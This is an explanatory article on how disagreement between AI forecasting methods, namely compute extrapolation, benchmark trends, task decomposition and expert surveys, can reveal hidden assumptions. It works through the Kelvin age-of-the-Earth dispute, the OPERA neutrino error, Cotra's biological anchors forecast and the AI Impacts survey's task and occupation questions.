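# Using disagreement between forecasting methods to find hidden assumptions in AI forecasts

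## Four ways to forecast AI, and what a gap between them can mean

AI forecasting means putting dates or probabilities on what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do and the effects that will have. Much of it concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, though some studies define the term by economic growth. There are no past cases to count, so forecasters start from something they can observe: the computing power used in training, scores on standard tests, the tasks that make up a larger job, or the opinions of informed people.

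Forecasting methods can give very different answers. A review by the research group Epoch AI, with figures from late 2022, compared ten forecasts of transformative or general AI. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates the computation AI needs from comparisons with brains and evolution, had a median date of 2052. A survey of AI researchers had a median of 2059, and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, had a median of 2043. A model that counts past research breakthroughs put the median after the year 3000. A cross-method gap is a difference between two methods' answers to what is meant to be the same question. If the gap is too large to be due to chance, at least one of the methods rests on a false premise or on a hidden assumption, which is a premise that a forecast depends on but does not state or test.

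### The four methods

In compute extrapolation, a forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI system with a given capability, then works out when a developer could afford that much. The second step depends on the price of computing, how much companies are willing to spend, and algorithmic progress, which is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Forecasters often combine these into effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. A developer with ten times the computation and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

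If a capability needs R times the effective compute of today's largest system, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is log R / log g years. *Forecasting*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, estimates that training compute alone has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2010 for the leading models. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes 4.8 years, and each further factor of a thousand adds another 4.8. The growth rates come from records of chips and training runs, but those records are not the source of R and can't show whether it is right, or whether compute is what today's systems lack.

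A benchmark trend extends the past rise in scores on a standard test, or benchmark, to forecast the score on a given date or the date of a given score. One widely used measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced it. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and compared those times with AI models' success on the same tasks. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the time horizon rose from about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to about three hours for GPT-5.

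The trend depends on which years the forecaster fits. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January 2026 revision of the task set, the time horizon doubles every 197 days over the full record but every 131 days from 2023 on. Over two years, it would grow thirteenfold at the slower rate and forty-eightfold at the faster one. Fitting a straight line to benchmark scores also assumes that equal steps in score are equal steps in capability, and collecting more scores does not test that assumption. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that scores can usually rank models but cannot measure how large the differences between them are. For example, the last fraction of a percent may be all that matters for an autopilot, while any success rate above zero could be transformative for scientific breakthroughs.

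Task decomposition splits a question into tasks or steps, estimates each one, and combines the results. One model in Epoch AI's review forecasts the arrival of whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, from four components: hardware, funding, brain scanning at sufficient resolution, and enough neuroscience to interpret the scan. Emulation arrives when the last component is ready. The model treats the four dates as independent, but Epoch AI points out that rapid progress in scanning would probably speed up the neuroscience. If each component has an even chance of being ready by some year, the chance that all four are ready is one in sixteen if they are independent, but one in two if they all become ready at the same time. The separate estimates don't show how closely the components are linked, or whether the list is missing one.

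Decompositions of work often need a figure for uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's work. An uplift of 2 turns a ten-hour job into a five-hour one.

An expert survey collects dates or probabilities from many informed people and summarises them, usually by the median. It relies on the respondents knowing something useful about the question and resembling the people who did not reply, and the answers alone cannot establish either. The 2022 survey in Epoch AI's review went to 4,271 researchers, and 738 (17%) replied. Researchers who expect AI soon may be more inclined to answer.

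Some studies turn instead to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. This partly addresses the first worry, but skill on questions that resolve within a year or two may not carry over to questions about the middle of the century. Even short-term forecasts can soon look wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra reported that software forecasts made on 14 January 2026 already felt much too conservative a month later.

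### Five causes of a gap

Two methods can disagree by chance even if neither is flawed. A survey reaches only some researchers, and a trend line is fitted to a limited number of models. METR's original task set gave a doubling time of 165 days from 2023 on, with an uncertainty range of 129 to 211 days. The revised figure of 131 days is just inside that range.

A target mismatch arises when two methods forecast different things under one name. Samotsvety's eight forecasters estimated when a system would be able to pass an adversarial Turing test, in which the machine competes with a human from the top 5% who can consult experts. The brain emulation model estimated when a technology that transformative AI may never need would arrive. Epoch AI put both forecasts in one table and warned readers that the definitions differed. Both methods may be right about their own target, and new data won't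 reconcile them until they use a common definition.

A forecasting model can be wrong because one of its inputs is false or because it combines its inputs incorrectly. It can be hard to tell which from the final dates. Epoch AI, for example, could not determine whether the forecasters with earlier dates rejected the published models or accepted their reasoning but preferred other numbers. One check is to hold the model fixed and try every defensible value of the disputed input. If one of those values closes the gap between the forecasts, the input is probably the source of the disagreement. If none does, the model's structure is the more likely source.

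The remaining cause is faulty measurement. If the data are wrong, analysts who use them correctly still get a wrong answer. Faulty measurement can also produce false agreement. The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a statistical summary of many benchmarks, both show AI progress speeding up in 2024. Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could have bent both curves at once, because people design and choose benchmarks to separate the models of the day. Lewis does not show that this happened, but the agreement between the curves cannot rule it out. Both methods rely on the tests being sound, which makes this a shared assumption, a premise that two methods have in common and that their agreement therefore cannot test.

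### When a gap is surprising

Whether a gap needs an explanation beyond chance depends on how far apart the two answers would normally fall. Let the errors of two forecasts have standard deviations s1 and s2, in years, and let r be the correlation between the errors: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they rise and fall in step. If neither method has a systematic fault, the difference between the answers has an average of zero and a variance of

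s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2

The square root of this is the typical size of a harmless gap. A gap more than about twice that size is surprising.

If one forecast has a median of 2032 with s = 4 and another has a median of 2047 with s = 6, the gap is 15 years. With r = 0, the variance is 16 + 36 = 52 and the standard deviation is 7.2 years, so the gap spans 2.1 standard deviations. With r = 0.5, the last term subtracts 24, which reduces the variance to 28 and the standard deviation to 5.3 years, so the gap spans 2.8 standard deviations. The probabilities in the table hold if the errors follow a normal distribution.

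| Correlation of errors (r) | Standard deviation of the difference | The 15-year gap in standard deviations | Chance of a gap of 15 years or more | Chance of agreement within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 years | 2.1 | 3.8% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 years | 2.8 | 0.5% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 3.7 years | 4.1 | 0.005% | 58% |

Shared inputs raise r. If two forecasters use the same series of chip prices and the series is wrong, both dates shift in the same direction, and much of the error cancels in the gap between them. A wide gap between closely related methods is therefore more informative than the same gap between unrelated ones. But agreement between methods that share most of their inputs is weak evidence, because they will usually give similar dates whether or not the inputs are true. Errors are somewhat correlated even without shared data, because a war or chip shortage that delays the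 forecast event makes every forecast too early by the same amount.

In practice r is a judgement, and s depends on how honestly the forecaster reports uncertainty. If the stated s is too small, ordinary scatter will look like a fault. Wide uncertainty has the opposite effect. In Epoch AI's table, Cotra's model gives a 10% chance by 2031 and a median of 2052, which implies an s of about 16 years on the early side. The Samotsvety forecast gives 10% by 2024 and a median of 2043, so its s is about 15. The nine years between the medians come to 0.4 standard deviations at r = 0 and only 1.3 at r = 0.9. A gap this small doesn't need a hidden assumption to explain it, though there may still be one.

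The formula also fails for distributions with tails that extend for centuries, as several in that table do. Comparing probabilities for a fixed year makes more sense for those. Cotra's model gives 47% by 2050, while Tom Davidson's, which is based mainly on how long AI research has gone on without success, gives 11%.

Pooling forecasts, or combining them by a fixed rule such as an average, hides the gap between them without explaining it. An example in *Forecasting* combines an estimate of 3–4 years between breakthroughs with one of 1.5–2 years to get 2–3 years, a range that neither method gave. Reconciliation, which means finding out why forecasts differ and correcting them before any pooling, takes longer. Two cases from outside AI, both long settled, show what it involves.

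### Kelvin, Perry and the age of the Earth

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated the age of the Earth from its heat. His paper *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* supposes that the planet began as molten rock, solidified, and has lost heat by conduction ever since. The cooled outer layer thickens with time, and as it thickens the rise of temperature with depth near the surface becomes gentler. Miners and well-borers had measured that rise, so Kelvin could solve for the time:

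age = T² / (π·κ·G²)

where T is the starting temperature above that of the surface, G is the rise in temperature per unit of depth, and κ is the rate at which rock lets temperature differences spread. With T at 7,000 degrees Fahrenheit and G at one degree per 50 feet, the answer was 98 million years. Kelvin knew that the inputs were rough and allowed a range of 20 million to 400 million. The range covered doubt about the numbers. It made no allowance for the possibility that heat moves through the deep Earth in some other way.

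Geologists needed more time than this, and the gap grew. The geologist Archibald Geikie described the dispute in the journal *Nature*, and a New Zealand newspaper reprinted part of his piece in July 1895 as *Geological Time*. Geikie wrote that his colleagues had been willing to accept 100 million years, but some physicists had since cut the figure to under 10 million. The geologists insisted that the physicists' argument must contain a flaw, but they could not find it.

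Better data had made the estimate of the Earth's age less accurate. In 1893 the American geologist Clarence King used new laboratory measurements of melting rock to lower the estimate to 24 million years, and Kelvin accepted a similar figure in an 1895 letter, reproduced in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*. Kelvin closed the letter with a passage from King, who held that the match with separate calculations of the Sun's age, which gave 15 to 20 million years, "certainly strengthens the physical case".

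The engineer John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, rechecked the physics because the geologists and biologists were so united against its result. Perry wrote in *Nature* in 1895 that it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation", and examined the assumptions instead. Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter reconstruct his argument in *American Scientist* (2007). Kelvin had assumed that the Earth was rigid and uniform. If instead only a thin outer shell is solid and the interior churns like a fluid, the interior keeps bringing heat to the base of the shell, the shell stops thickening, and the temperature gradient near the surface stays steep for far longer. With a shell 50 kilometres thick, the measured gradients fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. The modern estimate of the Earth's age is about 4.5 billion years.

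Kelvin responded to a different point, Perry's suggestion that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock. He cited new measurements by Robert Weber, which showed no real change in conductivity with heat in basalt and marble, and a decline in rock salt, quartz and anhydrite. Kelvin had the better evidence on conductivity. *On the Age of the World*, an article in the *Geological Magazine* that year, took the experiments as almost certain proof against Perry's hypothesis and concluded that geologists would have even less time than they had supposed. But the experiments tested an input to Kelvin's model, and the error was in the model's structure. Kelvin also had evidence for a rigid Earth, since the tides show that the outer 1,500 kilometres of the mantle are as stiff as steel. Perry replied that rock can be stiff over hours and still flow over millions of years.

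England, Molnar and Richter added radioactive heat to Kelvin's own model of the Earth and found that it hardly changed the answer, although many people had come to believe that ignorance of this heat was his mistake. Conduction can carry heat out of only the top 100 kilometres in 100 million years, and most of the radioactive heat lies deeper. An undiscovered source of energy does explain the error about the Sun, which runs on nuclear fusion. King's match between the two ages therefore came from two unrelated mistakes. According to the account in American Scientist, the geologists' own estimates were just as wrong as Kelvin's and often more so. They were right that the physics had a flaw, and the gap between their estimates and Kelvin's gave Perry a reason to look for it, but the gap did not show the Earth's true age.

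### The OPERA neutrinos

On 23 September 2011 CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, announced that neutrinos, which are nearly massless particles, appeared to travel faster than light. OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, had recorded more than 15,000 of them from a beam that CERN sent through 730 kilometres of rock. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, their speed appeared to exceed that of light by about 20 parts per million, so they arrived some 60 nanoseconds before light would have. On OPERA's own estimate of its errors, the gap between theory and measurement was about six standard deviations, too large for chance to be a serious explanation. But relativity had a long record of success, and neutrinos from a supernova in 1987, at much lower energies, had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion.

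The OPERA team repeated the measurement that autumn with pulses only three nanoseconds long. They detected twenty neutrinos, which arrived early by about the same amount as before. The repeat could have exposed a mistake in matching neutrinos to the protons that produced them, but not a fault in OPERA's clock, because both runs used that clock and its errors had a correlation close to 1 between them. ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, measured seven neutrinos from the same short-pulse beam. CERN announced in March 2012 that all seven had travelled at a speed consistent with that of light.

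By then the OPERA team was already checking its timing chain. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011, revised July 2012) traces the error to an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre that carried the time signal from a satellite receiver to the detector's master clock underground. A poor connection dimmed the light in the fibre, so the clock registered the signal about 73 nanoseconds late and every neutrino's time stamp was too early. An oscillator that ran slightly fast partly offset this error. After both corrections, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light.

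The fault could be dated from particles produced by cosmic rays, some of which cross OPERA and then LVD, another detector 160 metres away. The time difference between the two detectors had jumped around August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the fibre. The team had measured the fibre's delay in 2006 and 2007 using different techniques, and the two results agreed and were correct. The hidden assumption was that the delay had stayed the same during the three years in which OPERA collected its neutrinos.

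## The 2020 biological anchors forecast and the speed of algorithmic progress

Ajeya Cotra built the biological anchors model as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and posted it for comment in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. It became the standard example of compute extrapolation. The model's median date for transformative AI, about 2052, can't be checked yet because transformative AI has not arrived. But Cotra also estimated how fast hardware and algorithms would improve and spending would grow. Several years of data now exist on all three, and her estimate for algorithmic progress was much too low.

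### From the brain to a date

The model measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

Nobody could directly measure how much computation a transformative system would need, so Cotra based her estimate on biology. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, she treated the brain as a proof of concept, reasoning that the amount of computation that "trained" it should be enough to train a general intelligence. That amount can be interpreted in different ways, so she used six interpretations, called anchors.

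The lifetime anchor is the computation that one brain performs while a person grows up. The evolution anchor is the computation that all animals' nervous systems performed over evolutionary history. The genome anchor is the computation needed to train a neural network with about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other three anchors are the computation needed to train a network that runs at roughly the speed of a brain. Cotra's median for the network's speed was ten times her estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for the brain itself. These three anchors differ in horizon, which is how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. If the feedback takes weeks instead of seconds, each training example requires far more computation.

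The table shows Cotra's median requirement under each anchor with 2020 algorithms, and how far and how fast she expected better algorithms to reduce it. Hobbhahn (2022) lists the weights in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Time for the requirement to halve | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | about 100-fold |
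| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | about 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | about 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | about 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | about 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | about 100,000-fold |

The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra kept the other 10% for the chance that none of the anchors is right. Each anchor has a wide spread around its median, so the weighted mixture covers a huge range of possible requirements.

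Cotra estimated what a developer could afford by assuming that the computation a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would grow quickly at first and eventually only as fast as the economy. For each year, the model adds up the probability of all the requirements that a developer could afford by then. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that this gave a median of 2052 and an almost 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Both figures describe when somebody could afford to train such a system. Hobbhahn guesses that building it and putting it to work could take up to four more years.

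Cotra also ran the model with conservative inputs and again with aggressive ones. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that the model gives a 2% chance of transformative AI by 2036 with the conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with the aggressive inputs.

### One study of image recognition

Cotra acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any other main component of the model. Scott Alexander reprints the passage in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026).

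Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six leading open-source models from 2012 to 2019 that recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained each model until it matched the original performance of AlexNet, the neural network that set a new standard on ImageNet in 2012, and recorded the FLOP this took. EfficientNet-B0, the 2019 model, needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. A curve fitted to the six results shows the required computation halving about every 16 months, so algorithms became about 1.7 times as efficient each year.

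Two other pieces of evidence indicated similar or slower rates. Between 1996 and 2017, the time software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved every 13 months. Katja Grace's 2013 study of six areas of computing, which Cotra knew mainly through a colleague's summary, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then chose slower rates than Hernandez and Brown had measured. She reasoned that large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark such as ImageNet, but nobody could work directly on a transformative system that did not exist. Progress would have to come indirectly, through methods that happened to carry over from image or language models, and might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her halving times of two to 3.5 years correspond to gains of 1.2 to 1.4 times a year. She expected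 many readers to want a different number, and some to think she should have adjusted in the other direction.

They would have been right. Alexander cites later research in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. There is more left to improve in a hard task like training the most capable model possible than in matching AlexNet, which was easy by the end of the 2010s, when researchers had already found most of the large compute savings.

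MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers a more specific explanation. It found that some innovations save a larger share of computation as training runs get bigger, and that these account for most of the past decade's efficiency gains. The other innovations tested, whose savings don't depend on scale, add up to less than a tenfold gain. Hernandez and Brown held performance fixed at AlexNet's 2012 level, so each better algorithm reached the target with a smaller training run. This made their method poorly suited to detecting savings that appear only in large runs.

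Cotra's model also assumes that algorithmic progress and computing power are independent. If MIT FutureTech is right, they aren't, because some of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs and would slow down if the runs stopped growing.

### Crox's comparison with later data

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a successor to Cotra's model. It adds a feedback loop in which AI, as it takes over more tasks, attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which leads to better AI. According to Alexander, this change moved the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2053 to 2043.

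In 2025, John Crox compared this model's inputs with data from Epoch AI. In Alexander's account, which also covers Cotra's inputs, both models had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, but the true figure was 10.7-fold. Both forecasters came close on spending and hardware prices. Their large mistake was on algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure was 3.0 times. They also made a smaller mistake by leaving out the lengthening of training runs.

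Small differences in annual growth compound over a long distance. Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. The log R / log g formula then gives a wait of 21.6 years (12 / 0.556) at 3.6-fold annual growth and 11.7 years (12 / 1.029) at 10.7-fold annual growth.

The next table changes one input at a time. The old forecasts implied that physical computation would grow about 2.8-fold a year (3.6 divided by 1.3).

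| Inputs | Physical computation, growth per year | Algorithms, gain per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to cover 10¹² | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old forecasts | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate, unadjusted | 2.8 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 17.7 | 2038 |
| Epoch AI's rate for algorithms only | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 13.0 | 2033 |
| Epoch AI's rates for both | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 11.7 | 2032 |

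Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for about four years of the ten-year error. Most of the rest comes from the gap between progress on ImageNet and at the frontier, so her forecast would have been far off even if she had used the study's figure without adjusting it.

The first row gives 2042, ten years before Cotra's median, because the calculation keeps growth constant. In her model, spending growth slows, and so does algorithmic progress, because she limited how much algorithms could ever improve. This limit can remove almost all the benefit of faster algorithmic progress. An example uses the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, and assumes that physical computation grows 2.8-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP. If the requirement halves every two years, as Cotra assumed, a developer can afford the training run after 19.2 years. If algorithms instead improve threefold a year,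 they reach their thousandfold limit in 6.3 years, physical computation has to supply the other 8.5 orders of magnitude, and the wait is 19.0 years. Without the limit, the wait would be 12.4 years.

This assumes that requirements stop abruptly at the limit, whereas in Cotra's model they approach it gradually. Still, Alexander's view that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast "very close" is right only if the correction also removes the limit.

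Crox's own article, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), differs from Alexander's summary in ways that affect the diagnosis. It puts growth in effective compute at about twelvefold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the interactive version of Davidson's model. Both accounts give the same figures for algorithms, so they differ only on physical computation. Measured in orders of magnitude a year, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall on Alexander's numbers but only about half on Crox's.

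Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's numbers. Crox produced this estimate by adjusting the original interactive model, which predicted that AI would be able to automate the whole economy in about 2040. Using the new growth rates moved the date to late 2034. Cutting the training requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² would alone have moved it to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then allowed for growth to slow as training runs became more expensive, which gave a mean of 2030 and scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035.

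The lower requirement came from a judgement about the AI systems of late 2024. Crox supposed that they could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, estimated the effective compute behind them, and used Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Crox calls the lower requirement the more debatable change and says the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. A date of 2030 therefore depends on a new guess as well as better measurements. The threefold rate for algorithms is also uncertain, since some critics think Epoch AI's method overstates it. Crox's conservative scenario uses a rate of 1.5.

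### Agreement between the model and the survey

Comparing the two methods' headline dates would not have revealed a problem. The 2022 expert survey's median of 2059 was only seven years later than the median from Cotra's compute extrapolation, and her distribution is so wide that chance could easily produce a difference of that size. A forecaster who saw only the medians would have thought the two methods supported each other.

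Such agreement may have made the model seem more reliable than it was. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that the model's output had been close to her overall view in 2020, because other ways of thinking about the question "didn't do much to push back". With the right growth rates and no ceiling on algorithmic progress, her model would have given a date in the early 2030s. The methods would then have differed by more than twenty years, and the compute extrapolation would have looked like the outlier.

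Comparing the inputs would have been more useful than comparing the dates. Cotra's halving times for algorithms, at 24 to 42 months, were longer than the 16 months in her main source and extended past the slow end of Grace's range. That discrepancy was visible in 2020, and Cotra explained why she had allowed it. Nobody had yet measured algorithmic progress in large language models, so the evidence could show that her number was shaky, but not that the true figure was about three.

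A reader's comment under Cotra's 2020 post came close to identifying the problem. The reader called the report the best thing written on AI timelines, but worried that the training requirement might fall faster than Cotra projected. The reader also objected to averaging her median with a date from another method, and thought people should instead change the model's inputs to match their own beliefs.

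### Three critics and the weak input

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that AI and brains use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses doesn't indicate how much AI will need. He compared this to power use, since a brain runs on about 20 watts but nobody expects AI to arrive when computers have 20 watts available. He also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing speed and predicted human-level AI by 2010.

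Yudkowsky also expected Cotra's date to be too late because researchers look for more efficient ways to reach a goal. Over thirty years, they would probably find a different method, not just a faster version of the one whose compute requirements she had estimated. Her model did allow for better algorithms by assuming that the compute required would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that he had been wondering what "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let the model produce a forecast of thirty years, a delay that AI forecasters had found comfortable for decades.

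He then applied the same rate of progress to past years. If algorithms improve that slowly, methods from before 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with only about twice its computation. Methods from 2006 should have been able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 with about fifty times the computation. Yudkowsky found both claims absurd. He did not train any systems to check, but anyone could have applied this test in 2020, and it correctly suggested that algorithms were improving faster than the forecast assumed. Crox's article offers some support for the test. In it, David Schneider-Joseph, who commented on the draft, notes that the transformer, the design behind GPT-2, does better than older designs at large scale and worse at small scale.

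Yudkowsky's own account of how AI would develop has done less well. He suspected that enlarging the GPT design would stop improving performance not far beyond the level of GPT-3. Alexander writes that the relationship between computation and performance has mostly held since then, and that no new paradigm had appeared by early 2026. He sees the main departure in 2024, when developers began to let models compute for longer before answering, but thinks it too small to count as a new paradigm. That is open to dispute, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about a hundred times the training computation of the model before, while GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 without an increase of that size. Forecasts based on training computation alone leave out this kind of progress.

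The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that the elaborate model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, would continue. If computing becomes cheap enough, even an extremely expensive way to build AI becomes affordable. Hardware prices turned out to be among the better inputs. But Nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms came from one paper on image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time "on the wrong things". The algorithm forecast was the input with the thinnest evidence, though he did not claim to know which way it was wrong.

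Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, came closest in 2022, when he argued that Cotra's rate was too low because transformers were improving faster than the vision models she had relied on. He also thought her rate left out better software for running AI chips and the help that AI would give researchers. He replaced her halving times with 1.3 to 1.6 years and changed several other inputs, including the weights on the anchors and the computing speed needed to match a brain. Together, these changes moved the median to about 2036.

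Even this correction was too small. Hobbhahn's halving times imply that algorithms become 1.5 to 1.7 times as efficient each year, which is roughly what Hernandez and Brown had measured on ImageNet and about half the yearly factor in Epoch AI's data. Only one of his changes pushed the date later, a slower fall in hardware prices, and in December 2023 he acknowledged that it was a mistake. By then his median was 2030 or earlier.

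Hobbhahn also noticed that Cotra gave the anchors wide distributions but used single fixed values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in hardware prices, which made her overall uncertainty too narrow. Noticing this earlier might have helped to find the error. Alexander agrees, and thinks a formal sensitivity analysis with a range of values for algorithmic progress might have identified it as crucial. Cotra did let readers change the inputs, but her best-guess model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

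### The dispute in 2026

Cotra's defenders have always put more weight on the framework than on the date. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, conceded on his blog Cold Takes that the model "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, and that they almost certainly won't. He valued the model as a rough bound, arguing that over this century computing power will go from too little to run a brain-sized model to more than even cautious estimates require. If something else then becomes the bottleneck, developers will have decades and strong incentives to deal with it.

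Alexander gave a more specific defence in 2026, arguing that the model correctly predicted that progress would come mainly from computing power and that effective compute would be a good way to measure it. He thinks the odd choice of anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, leaving the plausible ones in the middle. He concludes that one badly estimated parameter can ruin an otherwise sound forecast. Crox's results give some reason to doubt that only one parameter was wrong, since lowering the training requirement moved Davidson's date by at least as much as the new growth rates did.

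A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested another possible explanation, that social pressure may have more or less fixed the answer in advance, without any intent to deceive. If Cotra had started with the right figure for algorithms, she might then have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that she had little room to do so, because Hernandez and Brown's was the only study of algorithmic progress at the time. Cotra also cites Grace's study, so it wasn't the only one, but Alexander is right that even a generous reading of Hernandez and Brown's would have given a date that was too late.

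In reply, the commenter cited Cotra's 2022 update, which moved her median to about 2040. The update listed around five changes to the model, none of them a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress, so there had been other defensible ways to reach an earlier date in 2020. Cotra also wrote that most of the changes came from further thought and conversation rather than from events in the world. This does not prove that social pressure played a part, and the commenter admitted that the idea is hard to falsify. But if social pressure did affect Cotra's forecast, and the researchers who answered the survey felt the same pressure, then both forecasts shared an assumption about which dates sounded respectable, and the closeness of 2052 and 2059 was not independent evidence for either date.

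## One survey of AI researchers, two wordings, answers decades apart

In the 2022 survey, AI researchers answered two very similar questions. Their answer for when machines would be able to do every task was 2059, which seemed to support Cotra's model, but for every occupation it was 2164, more than a century later.

### How the surveys work

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the surveys under Katja Grace, whose 2013 study of algorithms Cotra had used. In 2016 the team wrote to 1,634 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2022 survey was nearly identical to the first and received 738 replies. In 2023 the team added four publication venues, offered each respondent $50, and received 2,778 replies (15%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of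 AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The team ran a fourth survey in 2024. Grace's *FAQ* (2025) described its results as "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026.

The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views on it. In 2023, 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. So enthusiasts probably don't dominate the replies, but many respondents may have been working out an answer for the first time.

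Each respondent gives three points on a curve of probability against time. Half of them give the number of years until an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points, then average everyone's probabilities for each year. The survey's median date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

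### Every task and every occupation

The task question defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation question defines full automation of labour as the point when machines could meet that standard in every occupation. Both questions exclude jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and concern feasibility, not adoption.

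| Survey | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap | Ratio of the two waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |

These dates are from the 2025 paper, which recalculated some earlier results and moved the 2022 survey's date for every task from 2059 to 2060.

Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, including the work of coordinating its tasks. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence and be at least as likely by any given year. It could even arrive first, because some tasks people do aren't part of any job. The survey answers instead put full automation later.

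Chance does not plausibly explain the gap, which exceeded sixty years in all three surveys. A difference between the two groups of respondents is not a plausible explanation either, because the team assigned the questions at random. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the task question and 774 answered the occupation question.

The method of averaging accounts for some of the 69 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the individual replies from 2023. The table shows the median replies.

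| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

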